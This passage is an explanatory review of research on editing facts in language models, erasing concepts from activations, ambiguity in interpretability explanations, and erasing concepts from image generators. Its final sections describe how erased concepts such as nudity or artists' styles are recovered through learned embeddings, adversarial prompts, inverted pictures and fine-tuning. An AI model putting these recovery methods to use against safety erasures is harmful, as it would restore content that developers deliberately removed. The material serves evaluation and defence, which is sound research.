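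Editing also reduced general abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because those models arrange or rescale their layers differently. Most worryingly, edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when their probability scores were excellent. The researchers fixed one suspected error in the published code, but the problem remained, and they could not determine whether another error or the edits themselves caused it.

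### The editors of 2026

Liu and colleagues start from the observation that a model can survive 10,000 edits made as one batch, although MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after about 2,000 made in sequence. (Their test used the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, which may be why AlphaEdit failed earlier than in the reproduction.) They show that the difference is avoidable. The batch solution after j edits depends on two sums:

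A_j = λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_j k_jᵀ)

B_j = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + r_j k_jᵀ)

W_j = W₀ + B_j A_j⁻¹

Here W₀ is the original matrix, and r_i = v_i − W₀k_i is its error on edit i. Each new edit adds one term to each sum, so an editor can add facts one at a time without storing every earlier key and value. Apart from rounding errors, the resulting weights are the same as if it had added all the facts at once.

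They also calculated an upper bound on the size of the weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, such as ROME, and logarithmically for methods that take earlier keys into account, such as AlphaEdit. For the new method, it stays constant. This is a convincing explanation of why long sequences of edits do so much harm, but it relies on assumptions about the keys, and bounding the weights does not guarantee correct answers.

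Sequential edits that match a batch edit are still only as good as the batch edit. When Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT all 1,000 of their facts at once on Llama-3-8B, it did much better than in sequence but still scored below 30% under realistic conditions. Liu and colleagues' result removes the extra loss in performance from editing in sequence, but it doesn't fix this low score or the ripple effects.

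Another 2026 editor, RoSE, is designed to make edits hold when a user rephrases a request. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests how well models follow instructions after up to 40 successive edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE beat AlphaEdit and two methods designed for continual editing throughout, scoring 64.9% at 40 edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, it led up to 20 edits, where it scored 67.3%, but fell to 59.2% at 40. These sequences are much shorter than the thousands of edits that Liu and colleagues tested, so the two methods address different parts of the problem.

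Other researchers have moved away from changing weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduces LightEdit, which retrieves relevant new facts, adds them to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's original answer during generation. It beat existing editors for continual updates on three benchmarks, which fits the earlier success of "Imagine that". A company that runs its own model may well prefer this approach, but anyone who downloads a model can leave out the retrieval.

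### Edits in text that do not reach the picture

In some newer models that produce both text and images, a language model interprets the prompt and passes its activations to a diffusion model. If an edit changes the language model's stored information about apples, the pictures should change too. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (June 2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues tested this with UniKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits. For example, they edited a model to describe apples as blue, then asked it for a picture of an apple without mentioning the color. Another model judged whether the picture matched the edit.

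They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the related method PMET on three models. In text, success reached about 92% for edits to relations, such as a person's occupation. In pictures, the best overall result was 18.5%, from a combination of method and model that succeeded in 76.3% of cases in text. Success in text was a poor predictor of success in pictures. AlphaEdit on OmniGen2 scored almost the same in text, 76.4%, but only 11.5% in pictures. The main results don't include an unedited model for comparison, so some of the matching pictures might have matched without the edits.

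The text scores are generous because they check only the first token of the answer. When the prompt placed the same object in a realistic scene, text success fell by roughly 70%, so part of the failure in pictures comes from the brittleness that Niu and colleagues found in text. Some edits also have no obvious visible result. A new occupation can appear as a uniform or a tool, but a picture rarely shows who created something. Shape was the hardest visual attribute to change in pictures, even when the model could state the new shape in words.

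The overall picture score rose for every combination of model and editor when the edited model was asked to write down what it could recall about the subject before drawing it. The largest gain was from 9.7% to 28.3%, for Ovis-U1 edited with PMET. The combination that scored highest without this step rose only from 18.5% to 19.3%.

To find out why the step helped, Gao and colleagues measured how much the edits changed the activations that reach the diffusion model. They used one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, which is 0 when the direction has not changed. On Ovis-U1, the edit alone produced a change of 0.018, and writing the fact out first raised this to 0.154. This model passes its activations through a fixed layer that reduces their size, which may filter out much of an edit. BLIP3o-4B has no such layer, and edits changed its language model's output far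 more, yet more than four-fifths of its pictures still did not match the edit. A change large enough to replace a word in the text can still be too weak to override what the image generator has learned about how apples look, or it can point in the wrong direction.

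## What can be proved about finding and removing concepts

Tests of an edit cover only the prompts and probes that somebody tried, but a proof can cover every probe of a certain kind. The strongest such result is for linear probes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when no linear probe can extract information about a concept from a model's activations, and how to reach that state with the smallest possible change to the activations.

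### A guarantee against linear probes

A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex. By the theorem, no linear probe achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

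If all classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear probe's average prediction over a class equals its prediction at the class's mean activation, so by convexity its average loss on the class is at least its loss at that mean. When all classes share one mean, the prediction there is the same for every class, which makes it a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear probe can beat the best constant guess under cross-entropy, because adding a small weight along the difference between the means lowers the loss.

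Having equal means is the same as having zero covariance between every number in the activation and every label. LEACE enforces this with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- μ is the mean of all the activations, so x − μ is how far this activation is from the mean.
- W "whitens" the activations, which means that it rescales them until they vary equally in all directions.
- P keeps only the part along directions that covary with the labels after whitening.
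- W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

Whitening keeps the change to the activations small. Suppose each activation is (u + c, u), where c is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and u is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so an obvious way to erase the class is to set the first number to zero.

| Class | Activation | First number set to zero | LEACE |
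|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods make the classes identical, but LEACE keeps the part of the first number that is predictable from the second. Its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the simpler eraser. Belrose and colleagues prove that no eraser of the form Ax + b gives the guarantee with a smaller average squared change. Mean projection, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used on BERT, can give the same guarantee but generally moves activations further.

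LEACE also removes few directions. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 directions, while the iterative method of Elazar and colleagues removed 360 and still left a probe that did better than always guessing the most common label. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, linear probes could predict gender no better than chance, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

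### What other readers can still find

If class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the points unchanged. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do no better than assign every point a probability of one half. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so a classifier that can compute this product separates the classes perfectly. Disc color in Othello-GPT has the same structure, because it is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

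Even against linear probes, the guarantee covers the loss, not the accuracy. For example, assigning a point to A whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1 gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank members of two classes whose means are equal. If class A has the values 3, −1, −1 and −1 and class B is always 0, both means are 0, but a random member of A ranks below B three times out of four.

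The model's next layer can also decode a concept nonlinearly. In the four-point example, the neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) add up to 2 for class A and 0 for class B, which makes the concept linearly decodable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased a concept at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. Removing part of speech from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser called SAL raised the error to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have made the model look much more dependent on part of speech than it is.

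### The cost of hiding a concept from every reader

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain an encrypted version of the concept, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open.

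One approach adds features, such as products of pairs of the original numbers, and then linearly erases the concept from the expanded set. This would work on the four-point example, but it protects only against probes that are linear in the expanded features, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They applied several earlier erasers to activations from a fine-tuned BERT and then trained nonlinear probes on the results. On three datasets, the probes could still predict the concept at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, even after the best of these erasers.

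Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, changes the activations in many small steps to reduce a measure of statistical dependence. With suitable settings and unlimited data, this measure is zero only if the activations and the concept are fully independent. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance, but it also made other information harder to recover. When probes could predict gender in the BERT biographies only at near-chance accuracy, a classifier could predict profession with only about 56% accuracy, or 61% if Obliviator had also used profession labels. The loss was smaller for more capable language models, which Akbari and colleagues attribute to a cleaner separation of gender and profession in those models' activations.

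Some loss is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on what perfect erasure can keep:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | C)

X is the original activation, Z the erased one and C the concept. The left side is the information Z retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the concept. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two in each of the concept's two classes. Identifying one takes 2 bits, and knowing the class leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the erased version can keep at most 1 bit. An eraser can reach this limit by pairing each activation in one class with one in the other and giving both members of a pair the same output. If the two activations in one class had probabilities of 90% and 10% within that class, this pairing would no longer hide the class, and perfect erasure would lose more information.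 The result assumes a finite set of activations and no overlap between classes, and applying it requires good estimates of the probabilities.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that two conditions are enough to remove a concept from an activation while keeping everything else. An encoder turns the activation x into z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept's label. The conditions are that the decoder always rebuilds x exactly and that z is independent of the concept, so no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from z. Training only approximates these conditions, but in tests on BERT representations of biographies, profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy, while accuracy on gender was near chance.

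The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. The biographies violate this assumption because women are more common in some professions than in others. Profession therefore carries some information about gender, so no method can erase all information about gender while preserving all information about profession. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of the assumption caused only small losses.

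### Searching without labels

These erasers all need labeled examples. Other methods look for concepts without labels, and some of them try to give each underlying factor in a set of pictures, such as an object's size or position, its own number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the best-known theorem about these methods in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They showed that the methods cannot succeed in general without labels, because other sets of factors explain the data equally well.

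For example, suppose that size s and brightness b vary independently, each following the same bell curve centered on zero. Define two mixtures:

p = (s + b)/√2 and q = (s − b)/√2

The mixtures p and q are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that takes p and q can convert them back to size s and brightness b and draw the same pictures. Unlabeled pictures, however many there are, therefore can't show that size and brightness are the real factors rather than the mixtures. Locatello and colleagues proved that independent factors with other smooth distributions also have infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on every old one.

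They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple pictures. The random seed and training settings affected how well a model separated the factors more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to identify the models that had separated the factors well without using labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on other data.

Extra assumptions can restore a unique answer. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that do not follow bell curves, a classic result shows that the factors can be recovered, apart from their order and scale. For example, suppose two independent factors vary evenly between −1 and 1, so their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near the diamond's left and right corners, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, so the rotated factors are not independent and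 a search for independent factors can reject them. The result does not extend to nonlinear mixtures in general. For those, researchers can add labels for some factors or use known relations between examples, such as neighboring frames of a video.

Sparse autoencoders rely on assumptions of this kind too, yet their dictionaries can still differ between training runs.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

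Researchers can avoid this ambiguity with distributed alignment search. They start with a guessed algorithm and look for a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables, under which swapping a variable's value between inputs changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

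Under a few further assumptions, a perfect match then provably exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible output must have some activation that produces it. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

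Because every activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the variable by itself. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they also used networks that could not do the task. In one, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The guessed algorithm had one yes-or-no variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size.

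They also used the matching-pairs task from the original study of distributed alignment search. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer of a small trained network, which looked like evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, more than 80% of swaps made with flexible maps produced the predicted answer.

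Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had exposed a similar problem with flexible probes. A network can also match an algorithm under every intervention without the match showing where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without flexible maps, a network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first or only the second is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

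The network was small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as logical steps, for a total of 45,543. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons, all with perfect results under swaps. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they attribute different steps to the network or put the same steps in different places.

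Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and nobody has counted the explanations for a large one. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

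### Ways to narrow the choice

The proof about flexible maps does not apply if the map must be linear, but this restriction assumes that the model represents the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers then knew of no counterexample in a pretrained large language model, although they had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. In the sentence task with names, linear maps also tracked the model's progress during training much more closely than flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally.

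A year later, the same researchers and several others showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that linear maps can mislead too. They considered a model in which one direction distinguishes male from female subjects and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two even though English grammar does not. Swapping "gender" between two sentences then pushes the activation along the verb direction, as if the model chose "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". They found a map like this in Pythia-1B. This differs from the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described because the model may normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes.

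Their other example is more plausible than the rule about verbs. To add 27 and 64, a model might store whether to carry a one into the tens column. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a linear map for which swapping values changed the model's answer as swapping the carry would, for instance from 91 to 81. Removing the two directions that the map used left accuracy on two-digit sums at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for both the intact model and the model with two random directions removed. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some dependence on these directions, but the result is strong evidence that the model does not need them for addition.

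Testing on new inputs can expose a map that does its own computing if the map fails outside its training examples. In the task with names, such a map failed on test sentences with names absent from training. But the same kind of map had passed an ordinary test on unseen sentences, even for models with random weights, and the spurious carry variable passed on unseen sums. New inputs are therefore useful mainly when researchers choose them to defeat a particular shortcut.

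Preferring simpler explanations assumes that the network uses the simplest method and that researchers agree on how to measure simplicity. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation this way, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

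Researchers can also give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict and control the model's behavior. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Researchers must then know what they want the explanation for. The directions found in Llama are good enough for changing the tens digit of a sum, but they are nearly useless for removing the model's ability to carry, because the model adds almost as well without them.

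## Erasing concepts from image models and attempts to recover them

Developers of image generators often want to remove an ability altogether, such as imitating a living artist. Once people can download the model, they can disable a filter on the finished pictures and leave out interventions that work only while the model runs, such as LoCo's swaps and SAeUron's changes to features. The direct solution is to retrain the model without the unwanted pictures, but this took 150,000 hours of processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the new model could still produce explicit pictures.

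In concept erasure, researchers edit the weights of a trained model to remove a concept. LEACE guarantees that linear probes cannot detect the concept in a model's activations, but this does not guarantee that an image model can no longer generate it. Researchers therefore judge these edits mainly by trying to bring the concept back.

### Training the denoiser away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It retrains the denoiser, the network that predicts the noise at each step, and aims for a model that generates a picture x with probability

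P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here P_old(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows the concept c, and η is the strength of the erasure. If c is "church" and η = 1, erasure makes a picture with a 1% chance of showing a church 100 times more likely than before, relative to a picture that certainly shows one.

To turn this goal into a training target, the method uses Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c)/P(x), and the fact that a noise prediction shows (up to sign and scale) how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. The result is

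ε_new(x_t, c) ← ε_old(x_t) − η[ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t)]

where x_t is the half-finished picture at step t, and ε_old(x_t) is the original model's prediction without a prompt. The part in brackets is what the word "church" adds to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates this difference, while ESD trains the model to move in the opposite direction. If one number in the prediction is 1 without the prompt and 3 with it, the target is 1 − 2 = −1 for η = 1 and −5 for η = 3.

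The model being trained generates partly finished images from the concept's name, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the training targets, so the method needs no photographs.

Gandikota and colleagues tested two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoiser and also removes traces of Van Gogh from pictures in other painters' styles. In a study of five modern artists and art styles, 13 people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely another picture was to be by the same artist. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, and ESD-x's pictures averaged 1.12. Genuine works by the artists averaged only 3.85, so people were not very good at recognizing a style.

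When the researchers used ESD-u to erase nudity, stronger erasure also did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. Setting the erasure strength η to 1 removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on those pictures by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% but lowered the accuracy by 34%. The researchers also said that nobody could get around the edit, even with access to the weights, but later tests contradicted this.

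### Solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a formula. Their method, UCE, changes the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn the prompt's text vectors into keys and values. For each matrix W_old, it looks for a new matrix W that minimizes

Σ_E ‖Wc_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

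E is the list of concepts to erase and P the list to preserve. The first sum makes each erased concept c_i produce the output of a substitute c_i*, such as "art" for a painter's name. The second keeps the outputs of the preserved concepts the same. The solution is

W = (Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

This is the same kind of least-squares problem that MEMIT solves for facts. To see what it does, let W_old be the identity matrix and replace "church" with "building" while preserving "castle" and "building":

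| Word | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| "church" (erased) | (1, 0) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| "castle" (preserved) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) |
| "building" (preserved) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |

A matrix with two dimensions cannot satisfy all three constraints, so the formula spreads the error among them. "Church" now gives nearly the output for "building" but keeps a little of its old output, and the output for "castle" shifts too. With fewer concepts than dimensions, the formula fails because the second bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version of the objective with a third term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

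UCE runs in less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues compared it with ESD-u by erasing ten kinds of object one at a time, without a list of concepts to preserve. The figures are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested object.

| Erased object | Unedited model | After ESD-u | After UCE | Other objects after ESD-u | Other objects after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
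| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

ESD-u sometimes removed only a distinctive part of an object, such as the crosses on a church, but left the building. UCE erased more on average and did almost no harm to other objects. It also erased 100 artists at once with little loss of quality. When it erased 500, the distance from real photographs (FID) rose from the original model's 14.5 to 72.4, even though the formula included a term to preserve 500 other artists. The researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum number of artists to draw well.

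UCE works on any model whose cross-attention has matrices of this kind, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). The same paper describes MACE, which trains a small LoRA addition for each concept and merges up to 100 of them with a formula. MACE works only on diffusion models and takes much more computation than UCE.

Another approach edits the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors for the denoiser. Earlier causal tracing had pointed to the encoder's first block as important for visual attributes. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, first tried pushing that block's output toward random directions. This cut the rate of explicit pictures on a set of test prompts from 24.8% to 0.75%, but ordinary pictures matched their prompts much less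 well (the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187). They think the early layers hold basic pieces of meaning that many concepts share. Their method, HiRM, changes only the first block's weights, but it chooses the changes by their effect on the last block, where the pieces have combined into a concept.

The edited encoder also works in the newer image model Flux without further training. This is convenient, but it also means that the edit leaves the image-generating network unchanged.

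### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

An edited model that draws a street when given the prompt "a church" may still be able to draw churches. Image models draw something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction, pictures of the concept become improbable whatever the input, and a prompt that names the concept produces something similar instead.

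They erased ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using UCE, both versions of ESD, and four other methods:

- RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's, each time erasing text vectors that would still produce the concept.
- STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them.
- Task Vector trains a model to produce the concept more, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.
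- Gradient ascent directly trains the model to give pictures of the concept a lower probability.

Then they tried to recover each concept. One test used a learned embedding, an artificial word vector adjusted until it leads the edited model to produce the concept. Another used a search for adversarial prompts. A third added extra random noise after each denoising step to push the model onto paths it normally does not take. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier detected the erased concept, and its last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts.

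| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompts | Extra noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
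| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All the methods score below 5% with ordinary prompts, but their scores differ by as much as 70 points with the learned embedding. UCE and ESD-x do worst, which makes sense because they change only how the model responds to the prompt. A new word vector can get around that change, and the layers that draw churches are still there. Lu and colleagues class these two methods and ESD-u as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closest to destruction.

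The methods that resist recovery best also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. STEREO's accuracy on them is 22 points below UCE's. But the harm is not always proportional to the resistance. ESD-u's accuracy is less than 5 points below UCE's, and the learned embedding recovers the concept less than half as often as it does with UCE. It is also unclear how specific an erasure should be. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch, whose style is related.

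The two categories don't fit every method. STEREO appears to destroy the concept, but the concept returns in 21.2% of pictures when the original model runs the first 10 steps. Task Vector resisted the learned embedding, but the edited model could still recognizably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. In a few cases, extra noise brought back a church that gradient ascent or STEREO had erased, even though the embedding and the adversarial prompts had both failed.

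In the filling-in test, the classifier recognized the concept in 62–69% of pictures from each edited model, compared with 78% for the original. These results are less useful than CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. The CLIP scores fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

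Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated as the erasure became stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often converged on one replacement for the concept, while the ESD models generated a variety of replacements. This is what we would expect from the two categories, although a model that avoids the concept can also converge on one replacement.

### Embeddings and inverted pictures

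Inversion, a common first step in editing a photograph with a diffusion model, runs the denoising process backward to find starting noise from which the model will redraw the photograph. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether inverted pictures and learned embeddings bring back erased concepts. They used ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and ships, and three erasure methods, one of which, Receler, includes training against adversarial prompts. They prepared the inputs on either the edited model or, for cases where its weights are unavailable, the original model. They then used an object detector to check for the concept, which it found in 96.1% of the unedited model's pictures.

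| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Picture inverted on the original model, no prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Picture inverted on the edited model, no prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

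Training against adversarial prompts protected Receler from those prompts, but much less from learned embeddings and hardly at all from inverted pictures. An erasure can therefore resist one kind of input and fail on another. UCE's 95% without a prompt is unsurprising because UCE changes only how the model uses the prompt.

Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy, IRECE. Partway through denoising, it finds the patches where cross-attention to the concept's name is strongest and replaces them with fresh noise. For pictures inverted on the edited model, this lowered the recovery rate to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. Like LoCo's swaps, IRECE is applied only during generation.

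### Fine-tuning on something else

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on a few photographs of their own, for example to make it draw their dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether this undoes an erasure even when the photographs have nothing to do with the erased concept. They fine-tuned edited models on four pictures of a dog for 200 steps and then used ordinary prompts for the concept. With DreamBooth, one of three common fine-tuning methods they tried, the results were as follows:

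| Erasure method | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after | Gun, before | Gun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 8% | 2% | 24% |
| UCE | 2% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| SHACE | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

UCE was among the methods least affected by fine-tuning here, even though it is one of the easiest to defeat with a learned embedding. Persistence through fine-tuning is therefore separate from robustness to adversarial inputs, and researchers have to test both.

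Li and colleagues propose SHACE as a remedy. They fine-tuned the original model on several unrelated subjects and looked for attention heads whose outputs barely changed. They then froze the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so that the edit had to go into other parts of the model. They reason that later fine-tuning tends to preserve and reuse the stable heads, so an edit stored there would be fragile.

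The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Without any frozen heads, recovery of the gun after fine-tuning rose from 0% to 34%, so freezing heads helps. But on ordinary prompts, freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones worked at least as well as freezing the stable ones, with 4% recovery each. Choosing the stable heads helped mainly against adversarial prompts, where recovery after fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable ones. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that SHACE, like other weight edits, gives no general guarantee if someone fine-tunes the model on the erased concept.

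### Does recovery show that the concept was never removed?

Many of these papers treat a recovered concept as proof that it had been in the model all along. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, make the argument with inverted pictures. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. For pictures of each concept, they found starting noise from which the edited model would redraw the picture, and then asked whether that noise was plausible, since a diffusion model normally starts from random noise that follows a bell curve. Their measure is

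relative distance = (distance of the erased concept's noise from normal noise) / (distance of ordinary pictures' noise from normal noise)

A successful erasure should give a high value, because the model should need very unusual noise to draw the concept. The highest value was only 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many values were close to the unedited model's. The edited models also redrew the pictures accurately. Rusanovsky and colleagues found many different starting points for the same picture, and they conclude that information about the erased concepts remains in the models.

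But inverted noise comes from a picture of the concept, so it may carry the concept into the model. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, inverted the jumbled picture on a model with churches erased, and had the model regenerate it from the resulting noise. When they put the squares back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. The model is unlikely to have stored this particular jumble, so it was probably reproducing what the noise contained, and it could do the same with an intact church.

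The test does not refute the original argument, though. A classifier's confidence that the reassembled picture showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The noise needed for the jumbled picture was less plausible, and the model redrew the picture much less accurately, at 15 decibels, which means ten times the squared error of the 25 decibels the researchers count as good. The model therefore handled a real church better than a jumbled one, but the same might be true of any natural picture.

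Learned embeddings raise the same question. They are made with textual inversion, which was designed to let people add their own subjects to a model from a few reference pictures. An embedding may therefore make the model generate a church by combining towers, arched windows and stone, concepts that the erasure did not change.

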